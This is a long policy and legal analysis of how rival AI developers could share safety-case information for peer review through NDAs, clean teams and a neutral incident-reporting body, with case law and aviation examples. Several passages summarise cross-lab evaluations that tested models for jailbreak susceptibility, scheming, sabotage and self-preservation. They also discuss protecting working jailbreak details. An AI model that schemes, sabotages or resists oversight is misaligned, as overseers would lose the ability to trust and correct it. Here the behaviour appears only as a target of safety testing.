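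B will also want a list of named readers, a right to reject any of them, and a ban on forwarding documents, even to the reviewer's manager. The reviewer will want to consult a lawyer and a colleague who knows more about some technical point. A quick procedure for adding names to the list would satisfy both sides. The ban should cover managers because they may press the reviewer for information about B. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have pressed the advisers on their stock market listings for insight into the other company's plans, and that some banks working for both have put up barriers between their deal teams. An engineer would find it harder to refuse such a request from a boss than a bank would from a client.

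The permitted use should be narrow. B would limit it to assessing one safety case and writing a report. But if the reviewer realizes that B's jailbreak also works on A's models, using the information to fix them would breach the agreement. A should ask for a second permitted use that lets the reviewer send A's security team a short warning. B should have a day or two to object to the wording, but no power to block the warning.

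### How a court enforced a use restriction

Martin Marietta Materials and Vulcan Materials, the two largest American producers of crushed stone, sand and gravel, discussed a friendly merger in 2010. Their NDA allowed each to use the other's information only to evaluate a business combination "between" them. The talks failed, and in December 2011 Martin Marietta made a hostile offer to Vulcan's shareholders.

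In *Martin Marietta Materials v. Vulcan Materials* (2012), the Delaware Court of Chancery issued an injunction that stopped Martin Marietta's hostile bid for Vulcan for four months, although the companies' NDA did not expressly prohibit such a bid. The court concluded that the NDA's reference to a combination "between" the companies meant one that both had negotiated. Martin Marietta had therefore broken the agreement by using Vulcan's information to plan the bid, and had broken it again by revealing some of that information in securities filings. Martin Marietta's own lawyer had added the word "between" to the draft when the company feared becoming a target itself. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the injunction.

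The decision is encouraging for B. It shows that a court may enforce the stated purpose of an exchange even if the recipient keeps most of the information secret, and that its order can block a business plan as well as a leak. Four months is also a long time in frontier AI. But Vulcan had an advantage that B would lack. Martin Marietta's hostile bid was public, so Vulcan knew about it on the first day and got much of its evidence from the securities filings.

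### Why use is harder to police than disclosure

If the reviewer emails B's training notes to a colleague, the email leaves a record of the date and recipient. Suppose the reviewer instead returns to A and argues against an experiment that B's notes showed to be a waste of time. A saves a month of work, but even the reviewer's colleagues may not know why, and B has no copied file to search for.

The same access can also serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. *Anthropic revokes OpenAI access to Claude* describes how OpenAI connected Anthropic's Claude models to its internal tools through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, and checked how Claude responded to prompts about self-harm, child abuse material and defamation. Anthropic would have had little reason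 to object to the safety tests, but a rival could use the coding comparison to improve a competing product. Anthropic could end the access, but OpenAI would keep what it had already learned.

In *Waymo v. Uber*, Waymo alleged that a departing engineer had taken its know-how to Uber. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded more than 14,000 files before leaving in January 2016 to start a company, which Uber soon bought. The project, by then called Waymo, became suspicious when a supplier accidentally copied it on an email showing an Uber circuit board that looked like its own, and it sued in 2017. The judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors at issue, but also found that Waymo had tried to claim general engineering principles as secrets.

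Uber denied using Waymo's secrets and said the files had never reached its servers. The companies settled during the trial in February 2018, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used the secrets. Uber gave Waymo stock worth about $245 million and promised not to use its confidential information. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him. Waymo had a record of the downloads and a misdirected email, but use was still hard to prove. B would have no such evidence if A's reviewer simply remembered something.

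Elon Musk's xAI lost the main trade secret suit between frontier developers, which it brought against OpenAI. It first sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential information as he prepared to join OpenAI, and won a temporary order barring him from working on generative AI there. It sued OpenAI in September. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case against OpenAI on June 15, 2026, finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate its secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. xAI had already revised its complaint once. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the complaint still did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from xAI's former employees, and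 the judge did not let xAI revise it again.

A good NDA would put B in a stronger position than xAI. A would have signed for B's information, so B would not have to prove that A had received it. B could also sue for breach of contract without proving that every item was a trade secret, though it would still have to prove that A had used the information.

### What the reviewer remembers

Some technology companies add a residuals clause to their NDAs, which lets the recipient use whatever its employees remember unaided, provided they didn't memorize it on purpose. A will want one because without it, every later project in the reviewer's field could lead to a lawsuit, and A might have to move a good engineer to other work. B should refuse a general residuals clause because the most valuable facts in its file may be short enough to remember without trying, and the clause would in effect give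 A a free license to use them.

A reasonable compromise would let the reviewer reuse general skills and safety lessons, such as a better way to test a monitor, but not training methods, unreleased capabilities or commercial plans. B would give up some commercial advantage, since better monitoring also makes a product more attractive, but spreading such lessons is one of the purposes of peer review.

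Neither version can make the reviewer forget what they read. B also cannot count on a court to keep the reviewer away from related work, because the federal trade secret statute does not allow an injunction that stops people from taking a job merely because of what they know. The companies could agree on a cooling-off period instead. B's best protection for a truly valuable sentence in its training notes is to leave it out of the file.

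### Return, duration and remedies

B will want the reviewer to return or destroy every document within days and to certify that they have. The clause should mention AI tools, because a reviewer who pastes B's safety case into A's internal assistant leaves a copy in A's logs, and perhaps in A's future training data. B should either prohibit this or supply an assistant that runs on B's systems. But the reviewer needs to keep some evidence in case B later denies what the documents contained. An outside lawyer could hold a sealed copy that neither company may open unless there is a dispute.

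The reviewer would also like the duty of confidence to end on a fixed date, such as two years after the review. That may suit incident reports and test results, which go out of date, but it is risky for trade secrets. Some American courts have held that a company lost protection for information it had shared under an NDA because the NDA had expired. B should ask for a fixed term for ordinary confidential material and no end date for anything that remains a trade secret.

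B should copy the provision in the Martin Marietta agreement in which both companies accepted that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on this provision when it upheld the injunction. B may also ask for a fixed payment for each breach and a right to inspect A's records. A will resist the inspections because they would expose its own secrets to B, but it could accept an independent examiner. A will also want a cap on damages, and it should insist that a harsh review written in good faith is never a breach.

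An injunction works best before any damage occurs. If A has already trained a model with B's method, a court could order A to stop selling the model, but A's researchers would still know that the method works. If a jailbreak has reached criminals, an order against A will not stop them from using it.

### Control over publication

The publication clause has caused the most trouble. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks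 as saying that the companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers appeared to have progressed.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With newer firms, which are still getting to know its models, it keeps the right to review and approve what they write. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over entire reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that reviewers are free to mention any large cuts. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that seems to let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent, though the description leaves its terms unclear.

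Evaluators object that the companies already choose who reviews them. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards or legislation, developers could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

Anthropic's distinction between old and new partners is understandable, because a newcomer may not recognize a sensitive detail. But it would be a poor rule for peer review, where nearly every reviewer would be new and B would have a commercial reason to distrust them all.

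METR used a better arrangement for its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report. A company could still weaken a damaging conclusion by withholding the evidence for it. A's reviewer and B could limit this risk by agreeing that B has two weeks to mark specific secrets, that the reviewer may say where the cuts affected the argument, and that disputes go to a neutral person who has signed the same NDA.

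### Whistleblowers, regulators and courts

No NDA should stop a reviewer from reporting a crime. American federal law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A danger that breaks no law is a harder case. If B's monitoring is hopeless but no statute requires B to have any, the federal protection may not apply. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it is aimed at a developer's own staff, and A's engineer does not work for B. The European trade secrets directive goes further and protects people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to serve the public interest.

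The reviewer should therefore ask for a written right to report a serious danger to a named authority, even if the danger doesn't involve anything illegal. B will want to hear about the danger first and have time to respond. That is fair in most cases, but the reviewer shouldn't have to wait if harm is imminent or if B might conceal the evidence.

The NDA will also need an exception for regulators, partly because more laws now require outside scrutiny. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to giving qualified evaluators adequate access. The NDA should let A's reviewer answer questions from officials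 and such auditors. Where the law allows, B should receive notice so it can ask for confidential treatment.

B should word the exception for legally required disclosure carefully. Martin Marietta argued that securities law had required it to describe Vulcan's information in its filings, but it had created that duty itself by bidding for Vulcan. The court read the exception as covering only outside demands, such as a subpoena. Similar wording would stop A from publishing B's secrets after voluntarily taking a step that triggers a reporting duty.

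Court orders create another problem for B, because an injured customer could ask a court for the reviewer's warning, and the NDA would not keep it from the judge. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a developer released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. B's lawyers may therefore prefer that nobody write the warning down, which would defeat much of the purpose of the review.

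### What rival developers have actually exchanged

OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of these difficulties when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, because they exchanged very little secret information. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model, because they would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results in August.

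OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and at keeping a password secret. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On factual questions designed to provoke invented answers, they refused up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

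Anthropic tested for cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), sabotage and self-preservation. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic judged o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, including requests about making drugs.

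The exercise showed each company how its models behaved in situations that its own staff had not designed. Anthropic's scenarios included whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". But neither company attempted a full threat analysis or estimated how likely bad behavior was in the real world. OpenAI also cautioned against exact comparisons, partly because its testers had found some of the prompts by attacking particular models and then replayed them on the others. The exercise was closer to a product test than to a review of a safety case. It did not cover unreleased models and mainly examined how models behave, so it could not have established whether a company's internal monitoring works.

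A second attempt in 2026 was more formal. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for flaws and dangers. Each would have received API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to keep the other's data. The draft again excluded unreleased models. Ehsan notes that the companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. He suggests that a developer's lawyers could easily decide against such a deal, since revealing where a model breaks would hurt the developer's business immediately while the safety benefit is spread widely. That is plausible, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

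No rival developers are publicly known to have tested each other's unreleased models since then, but outsiders have had better access. METR tested internal models for its risk report, and Britain's AI Security Institute will keep testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

### Which information an NDA can protect by itself

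An NDA works best when B would notice a breach and a court could repair most of the damage. Safety conclusions meet this standard because a leak would do B little harm. Most incident reports also meet it once B has removed product plans and any details that would help an attacker. The contract matters more than usual for these reports, because a merely embarrassing incident may not qualify as a trade secret.

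An NDA can cover evaluation methods and results for released models, but not scores for an unreleased model, because an engineer who has signed one can still talk to a manager. For safeguards, B can show how its monitoring is designed and disclose that a jailbreak exists, but it should not rely on a contract to protect working instructions for the jailbreak. A leak would hurt people who are not parties to the contract, and damages paid to B would not help them.

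Training methods and unreleased capabilities need stronger protection than an NDA, because the receiving firm could benefit from them for years without leaving evidence. Commercial plans should be left out of the file, because a promise of secrecy does not solve the antitrust problem.

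## Setting up a clean team

Under a nondisclosure agreement, B depends on the good behavior of whoever reads its file. A clean team also limits who can read it. Merging competitors use clean teams because each needs the other's secrets but they may still be rivals a year later.

A buyer can't sensibly price a competitor without knowing its costs, its contracts and what its largest customers pay. It also wants to plan the combined business before the deal closes. The two companies have to keep competing until then, and some deals never close. If the buyer's sales managers have read the target's price list, they will still know its prices while they compete against it.

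In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large acquisition to notify the antitrust agencies and then wait before the buyer takes control. Lawyers call taking control early "gun jumping", and the Justice Department's *Complaint for Civil Penalties and Equitable Relief* (2025) against three oil companies lists obtaining competitively sensitive information among the signs of it. The Sherman Act also applies during the wait. A peer review could not violate the 1976 Act, because it involves no acquisition, but the merger cases are still the best guide to how much separation enforcers expect between rivals who have a good reason to share information.

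### The procedure, step by step

The FTC's 2018 guidance covers most of the steps below but does not mention a cooling-off period, which companies add in their own agreements.

1. Classify the documents. The target's lawyers decide which documents the buyer's whole deal team may read, which only the clean team may read, and which the target will not share at all. The FTC advises sharing the least information that a specific question requires, and less in the early stages, when many bidders may be looking.
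2. Choose the members. The buyer's outside lawyers check every candidate, including anyone who joins later, and exclude people responsible for competitive planning, pricing or strategy. Consultants often fill some of the places.
3. Sign the agreement. It names the members and states how they must handle the information and whom they may discuss it with.
4. Open a restricted data room, usually a website. The target hides customers' names and prevents readers from downloading or emailing files. Its lawyers also check whether a reader could work out a hidden name by combining several documents, which is easier in a market with only a few well-known companies.
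5. Analyze the data. Members keep their working files off the buyer's ordinary shared drives, where any colleague might open them.
6. Vet the report. The team combines and disguises the figures, so that executives learn, for example, that joint purchasing would save about 5 percent but not what the target pays each supplier. A lawyer reads the report before any executive does.
7. Release it to the executives who need it. If they have further questions, the lawyers review the answers too.
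8. Destroy the data when the bidding ends, including any analysis that the buyer's staff based on it. The target's lawyers follow up to make sure this has happened.
9. Begin the cooling-off period if the deal collapses. Members stay away from pricing, sales and strategy for competing products, often for six months to a year. If the deal closes, they can go straight back to work, because the companies are no longer rivals.

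The FTC also expects lawyers to monitor whether people follow the rules. If the lawyers discover a breach, they should stop it immediately, find out how anyone used the information, and consider telling the agency before its staff come across the documents.

### Who may join

A person's role in competitive decisions is a better guide than their job title to whether they can safely read a rival's documents. American courts developed this test in lawsuits where one company's lawyers ask to see the other side's secrets. In *U.S. Steel Corp. v. United States* (1984), a trade court had denied in-house lawyers access to confidential documents because it thought they could not avoid accidentally disclosing something. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that working in-house was not enough to exclude a lawyer. The trade court had to ask whether each lawyer took part in "competitive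 decisionmaking", which means advising on or participating in decisions such as pricing and product design "made in light of similar or corresponding information about a competitor". Courts later extended the test to outside lawyers, as Hricik and Germano (2014) describe.

The same appeals court refined the test in *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), in an opinion by Judge Linn. Island Intellectual Property had sued Deutsche Bank over patents on a banking service. Deutsche Bank wanted to bar anyone who read its confidential technical documents from working on related patent applications, and Island wanted an exception for its lead lawyer. The danger was that a lawyer who had read the documents might draft new patent claims to cover what Deutsche Bank was doing, perhaps without realizing it. The opinion quotes an earlier court's remark that people find it very hard to "compartmentalize and selectively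 suppress information once learned", however good their intentions.

Linn distinguished between patent lawyers by the work they do. A lawyer who only files drawings and forwards official letters poses little risk, and so does a supervisor who only assigns staff. A lawyer who chooses which inventions to protect and writes the claims regularly makes competitive decisions. The length and subject of any ban, the activities it covers and the information that triggers it must also fit the risk. Confidential financial data would not normally justify keeping a lawyer away from patent work, but details of an unreleased invention might. An interim order barred readers of the documents from related patent work until a year after the lawsuit ended.

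An engineer at developer A who attacks released models and has no say in what A trains next could join a clean team. A's head of alignment research could not join, because that person decides which training experiments get computing power. A senior engineer who runs A's internal monitoring and attends planning meetings is harder to judge. A lawyer should ask which decisions she will influence over the next six months and whether A is about to promote her.

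B should also check that the wording of any exclusion covers the right people. The Justice Department's proposed final judgment (2025) in the oil case keeps sensitive information from employees "directly responsible for the marketing, pricing, or sales" of a competing product. That makes sense for crude oil, but at an AI company it would let the director of research see B's training notes. The director doesn't set prices but could gain more from the notes than any salesperson. The FTC's broader exclusion of people responsible for planning and strategy is a better starting point, and B should add anyone who directs research.

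### How courts protect source code

Lawsuits between technology companies use an arrangement similar to a clean team. A judge can issue a protective order that lets a company's outside lawyers and approved experts read a rival's documents marked "attorneys' eyes only", but not the company itself. Source code usually gets stricter treatment. Under the model order that the federal court in Northern California publishes for patent cases, the owner keeps the code in a secured room, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Reviewers may not copy the code to their own devices. They may request printouts of limited portions for court filings or expert reports, but not just to read the code on paper. The owner learns the name of each outside expert in advance and can object.

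B could use such a room for its monitoring code and the working details of its jailbreak. But the model order also excludes experts who are past or current employees of a competitor, which would rule out every engineer at A. Courts can work with that rule because there are plenty of independent software experts. Reviewers can also only read material in such a room. To find out whether B's monitoring can catch a misbehaving agent, a reviewer will have to attack it, as METR did at Anthropic.

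Confidential information can leak by mistake even when a court order protects it. During Apple's patent litigation with Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, received the confidential terms of Apple's license with Nokia. In 2012 the firm failed to fully black out the terms in an expert's report, which then became available to dozens of Samsung employees. The mistake came to light more than a year later when, according to Nokia, a Samsung executive said in a negotiation that he knew the terms. The court ordered the firm to pay about $2 million of Apple's and Nokia's legal costs. A private review panel would have no such power, since only a court can punish a breach as contempt.

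### A filtered exchange that survived a lawsuit

In 2005, the health insurer UnitedHealth agreed to buy its rival PacifiCare. Both were preparing to join Medicare's new prescription drug program and negotiating with Omnicare, the largest pharmacy company serving nursing homes. PacifiCare got much better terms than UnitedHealth. After the merger, UnitedHealth dropped its own contract with Omnicare and joined PacifiCare's. Omnicare sued, alleging that the insurers had conspired to push down its prices.

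*Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2009) describes several layers of protection. PacifiCare's outside lawyers screened its documents before UnitedHealth saw them. One agreement restricted confidential material to UnitedHealth's deal team, and another put the most sensitive material in a "clean room" that only a smaller clean team could enter. Price information consisted of averages and ranges. UnitedHealth's head of corporate development testified that he never saw PacifiCare's nursing-home contracts because the company's antitrust lawyer had said he could not.

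After learning PacifiCare's average bid, an actuary working for UnitedHealth withdrew from UnitedHealth's negotiations with Medicare. According to Judge Tinder's 2011 appeal opinion, he handed over UnitedHealth's figures in a sealed envelope addressed to an executive who was not at the meeting, because the PacifiCare staff who were there had not withdrawn from PacifiCare's negotiations with Medicare.

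Information still got outside the deal team. One member testified that the team had consulted colleagues outside it because it could not otherwise judge whether the information was relevant. The judge thought that those colleagues might have used what they learned to benefit their own businesses, but that this alone did not suggest a conspiracy. The court record does not show who opened the envelope, or whether lawyers ever vetted the actuary's written summary.

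The appeals court upheld UnitedHealth's victory, relying on the general nature of the data, the legitimate need to value PacifiCare and the close supervision by outside lawyers, according to Paul, Weiss' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of “Buyers’ Cartel” Claim* (2011). The decision is encouraging for anyone designing a clean team, but it addresses only the antitrust question, on which Omnicare had to show evidence of a conspiracy and failed. B would care whether any of its information had leaked, even without a conspiracy, and some of PacifiCare's probably did.

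### What went wrong in other mergers

Two merging makers of welded aluminum tubes exchanged current and planned prices for individual customers, without aggregating them. The FTC considered this especially harmful because the companies competed in two highly concentrated markets. It challenged both the exchange and the merger, and the buyer had to sell two mills, according to Jones Day's *FTC Warns Parties on Information Exchanges* (2018). In another case, the chief executives of two hair transplant companies repeatedly told each other their price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The FTC did not challenge their merger, but it brought charges over the exchange.

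When the software company Computer Associates agreed to buy its rival Platinum Technology in 1999, the merger agreement required Platinum to get Computer Associates' approval before offering any customer a discount of more than 20 percent. A clean team could not have solved this problem, because the buyer was helping to set its competitor's prices. The companies paid a civil penalty of $638,000. In the Omnicare case, UnitedHealth also had a right to approve PacifiCare's large contracts, but the companies exempted contracts for the Medicare drug program.

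Flakeboard, a maker of particleboard, agreed in January 2014 to buy three mills from its competitor SierraPine. According to the government's complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States v. Flakeboard America Limited* (2014), SierraPine gave Flakeboard a list of one mill's customers, with their contact details and what they bought, and Flakeboard passed it to its sales staff. At Flakeboard's request, SierraPine delayed announcing the mill's closure by a day so that the sales staff could prepare to call those customers. The mill closed in March, while the Justice Department was still reviewing the deal. The companies abandoned the deal in September, but the mill stayed closed. They paid $3.8 million in civil penalties, and Flakeboard gave up another $1.15 million in profits. The Justice Department reduced the penalty largely because the companies had volunteered evidence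 against themselves.

The telecommunications company Altice bought PT Portugal, which competed with Altice's Portuguese businesses. The purchase agreement let Altice veto some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions before regulators had cleared the deal. Altice also gave instructions on a marketing campaign and received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement. The European Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in 2018, and the EU's courts later reduced the fine slightly.

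The oil producers XCL and Verdun, which shared management, agreed in July 2021 to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. XCL immediately halted EP's new drilling in Utah. EP gave XCL almost unrestricted access to its customer contracts, prices and daily production reports, and raised some customers' prices when Verdun told it to. This lasted 94 days, until the companies changed their agreement. In January 2025 they agreed to pay $5.68 million, which Gibson Dunn (2025) called a record for gun jumping. The settlement requires what Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Secures $5.68M HSR Gun-Jumping Penalty From 2021 Deal* calls a clean team agreement in future deals with competitors. Antitrust lawyers must supervise any exchange of sensitive information, and the recipient must delete it if the deal fails.

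Enforcers usually objected to more than the exchange of information. Flakeboard helped close a competitor's mill, XCL stopped a competitor's drilling, and Altice interfered in marketing. Peer reviewers who read B's file but have no control over its launch would be much safer. The most relevant warning for them is the hair transplant case, where the FTC acted on the exchange alone.

### A clean team for B's safety case

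If B allows six reviewers to examine its safety case, UnitedHealth's two levels of access would suit the review well. All six could read the main file, but only two could read a separate annex on training.

| Class | Who reads it | What leaves the room |
|---|---|---|
| Safety conclusions | All six, and their managers if B agrees | A verdict on each of B's claims |
| Incidents | All six | Causes and lessons, without product details |
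| Evaluations | All six | Whether each test supports B's claim, without scores for unreleased models |
| Safeguards and their flaws | All six read the design; only those who must reproduce the jailbreak see how it works, on an offline machine | A warning about what kind of safeguard fails |
| Training methods and unreleased capabilities | Two reviewers, and only the passages on which a safety claim depends | "Supported", "not supported" or "not shown" |
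| Commercial plans | Nobody | Nothing |

Vetting the report will be harder than in a merger. A merger lawyer can hide one customer among 50 or replace a price with an average, but everyone will know that this report is about B. The lawyer therefore has to remove details, and may not realize that a phrase about the order of training data reveals a valuable secret. A technical adviser who works for none of the five developers should help with the vetting.

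The more the lawyer removes, the less useful the report becomes. If it states only that the records don't support B's claim about training incentives, A's managers have to trust the two reviewers without knowing their reasons. Under the agreement, the managers should send any questions through the lawyer. The reviewers should also be able to write a fuller confidential report for B, because B needs to know the reasons to fix the problem.

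A clean team would help companies meet the internal-controls condition in the 2026 antitrust bill. Residual knowledge would remain, but the people holding it would have fewer chances to use it.

### What cooling off would cost

If six reviewers each spend two months on B's safety case, the review takes 12 person-months. If each then spends six months away from competing projects, that adds 36, for a total of 48. Ten such reviews a year, two for each developer, would take 480 person-months, equivalent to 40 full-time experts, or eight from each company. On average, only ten of them would be reviewing at any given time. By contrast, the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months.

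Most of the cost comes from the cooling-off period, so small changes to it make a big difference:

- A cooling-off period of one year, as in the interim order in the Deutsche Bank case, would raise the total from 40 experts to 70.
- Six months for only the two reviewers who read the training annex would lower it to 20. The other four could go back to work immediately, but not to jobs where they could exploit what they had read about unreleased models.
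- Two permanent teams of six could each complete five reviews in a row and cool off once at the end. They would need the equivalent of 16 experts, but each member would learn the secrets of several developers.

The second option is the best place to start because it follows the principle in *Deutsche Bank* that a restriction should match the information a person has seen. The third option starts to resemble a permanent inspection body.

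During the cooling-off period, reviewers could test A's released models, improve its security or write public guidance. But A would still lose them from the work it hired them to do, in order to protect B's secrets, so it may be tempted to send the people it will miss least. A common fund that compensates the reviewers' employers would reduce this temptation, though money won't fully make up for losing a good engineer in the middle of an important project.

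### Where the comparison with mergers fails

If a merger closes, the buyer owns the secrets its clean team has read, and the team's members need no cooling-off period. But A and B expect to compete for years, so each review would end the way a failed merger does, with the reviewers returning to a competitor of the firm whose secrets they read.

A merger also requires sharing information only once, for a limited time, whereas developers would need new reviews as their models change. With ten reviews a year and six new reviewers each time, 60 people a year would read a rival's file, and some would later change employers. Reusing reviewers would reduce that number, but each reviewer would learn more secrets.

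The hardest problem is finding someone who is both qualified and eligible. A manufacturer can hire accountants to compare two companies' costs because they don't need to run a factory to do it well. But the person at A who could best judge whether B's training rewarded deception may well be the person who designs A's training. Linn noticed the same difficulty with patent lawyers, whose most valuable qualities are often the ones that make them risky, and he proposed weighing the risk against the harm of losing that particular lawyer. B has no reason to accept this trade-off because A would be the one to lose the engineer.

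Regulators also scrutinize merger partners. The FTC discovered the hair transplant executives' exchange while reviewing their merger. No agency will read A's emails after a peer review, so the developers have to arrange their own checks. An outside lawyer could inspect access logs, search A's shared drives for B's documents and interview each reviewer at the end of the cooling-off period. These checks would detect carelessness more reliably than a deliberate, well-hidden breach.

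### Recruiting reviewers from elsewhere

Former employees of frontier developers are an obvious source of team members. Someone who left A a year ago still understands how monitoring systems fail and no longer advises A on anything. But their knowledge of current training methods will be out of date. Many will own shares in their former employer, which gives them a stake in B's failure, and others may want to start a company or return to work at one of the five. They should sell any shares or give up control of them, and accept the same cooling-off period as everyone else.

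Academics usually have no competing product. They can judge whether an argument follows from its evidence, but few have run a frontier training program or defended a system like B's. Some advise AI companies, and their students often join one. They also build their careers on publishing, so B would have to agree with them in advance on what they may publish.

The FTC recommends outside consultants for sensitive merger work. They can gain experience across several reviews, and a consulting firm can keep its staff away from competing projects more easily than A can. But a consulting firm that depends on five clients has a reason not to offend any of them. Few firms are suitable, and a nonprofit such as METR would probably want to set its own terms rather than join a team that the developers control.

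A mixed team would be the most practical choice. Four of the six reviewers could come from outside the five developers, and only they would be eligible to read the training annex. The other two could be engineers from rival developers who do not direct research. They would concentrate on incidents and safeguards, where their practical experience helps most. The team would sometimes need advice from a specialist at A who is too involved in A's research to join. UnitedHealth's team handled this by talking to colleagues outside the team. The AI reviewers should instead write a question that does not reveal B's answer, such as how monitoring usually fails when several agents share a password, and have the lawyer check it before it goes to A.

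## Reporting incidents through a neutral body

In incident reporting, a firm, or someone who works there, describes a failure to a neutral body that doesn't compete with the firm and can't punish anyone. The body's experts remove the details that would reveal who was involved, a step called de-identification, and publish the lesson. No rival sees the original account, which avoids a problem with clean teams, whose members learn a rival's secrets and then have to keep them. American aviation has used this design for 50 years, and railroads and hospitals have copied it.

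### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

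The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The program achieved little in its first year. The FAA then asked NASA, which had aviation researchers but no power to punish pilots, to run what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). A NASA paper from about 2002, *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, describes NASA as an honest broker. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA gains data for its research on human error.

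The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA does not let them hold jobs with the FAA or an airline while they work on the reports. A committee of aviation groups has advised the system from the beginning, and the 2002 paper credits the committee's members with persuading their unions and colleagues to use it.

### The path of one report

NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (June 2026) contains an account by the first officer of an MD-11, a large three-engine jet. The autopilot was landing the plane when, just before touchdown, it abruptly pushed the nose down and disconnected. The plane hit the runway hard and bounced. The crew climbed away and landed by hand on the next attempt.

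An officer can file such a report on NASA's website or by mail, but most reports come from airlines, which forward what their employees have already told them. NASA's *Supporting Statement* for 2025 gives a forecast of about 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA sends it to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. Otherwise, the analysts decide how urgent it is, match it with other reports of the same event and choose whether to study it in detail. An analyst may phone the reporter to ask, for example, whether the autopilot gave any warning. NASA therefore needs the reporter's name at first, unlike a fully anonymous system.

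The officer's name and contact details are on an identification strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the officer as a receipt and keeps no copy. It later destroys the original report. After that, NASA can't reveal the officer's name, even under pressure, because it no longer has a record of it.

The published account replaces the airport's name with the code "ZZZ" but names the aircraft, an MD-11, because the lesson concerns how that model lands itself. Another account in the same issue names the airport at Aspen, Colorado, because the approach there caused the pilot's trouble. Both accounts would have been useless without any specific details.

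Including the aircraft model in a report can reveal which airline it came from. Only a few cargo airlines have flown the MD-11 in recent years, so a reader can guess the officer's employer fairly easily, though the officer is harder to pick out from many colleagues. The FAA notes that the database once left out aircraft makes and models.

If a hazard is urgent, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned confusing pavement markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an open one. NASA cannot order such changes. In April 2026 it received 9,881 reports and issued 52 alerts, about one for every 190 reports.

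Reports that receive the full analysis go into a public database, which anyone can search. NASA doesn't check whether the accounts are true.

### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA promises not to seek reporters' identities from NASA and not to use their reports to punish them, except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still learn about a violation in another way, such as from radar. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that it may then record the violation, but will not impose a fine or suspend a license if the person meets four conditions:

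- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed another violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

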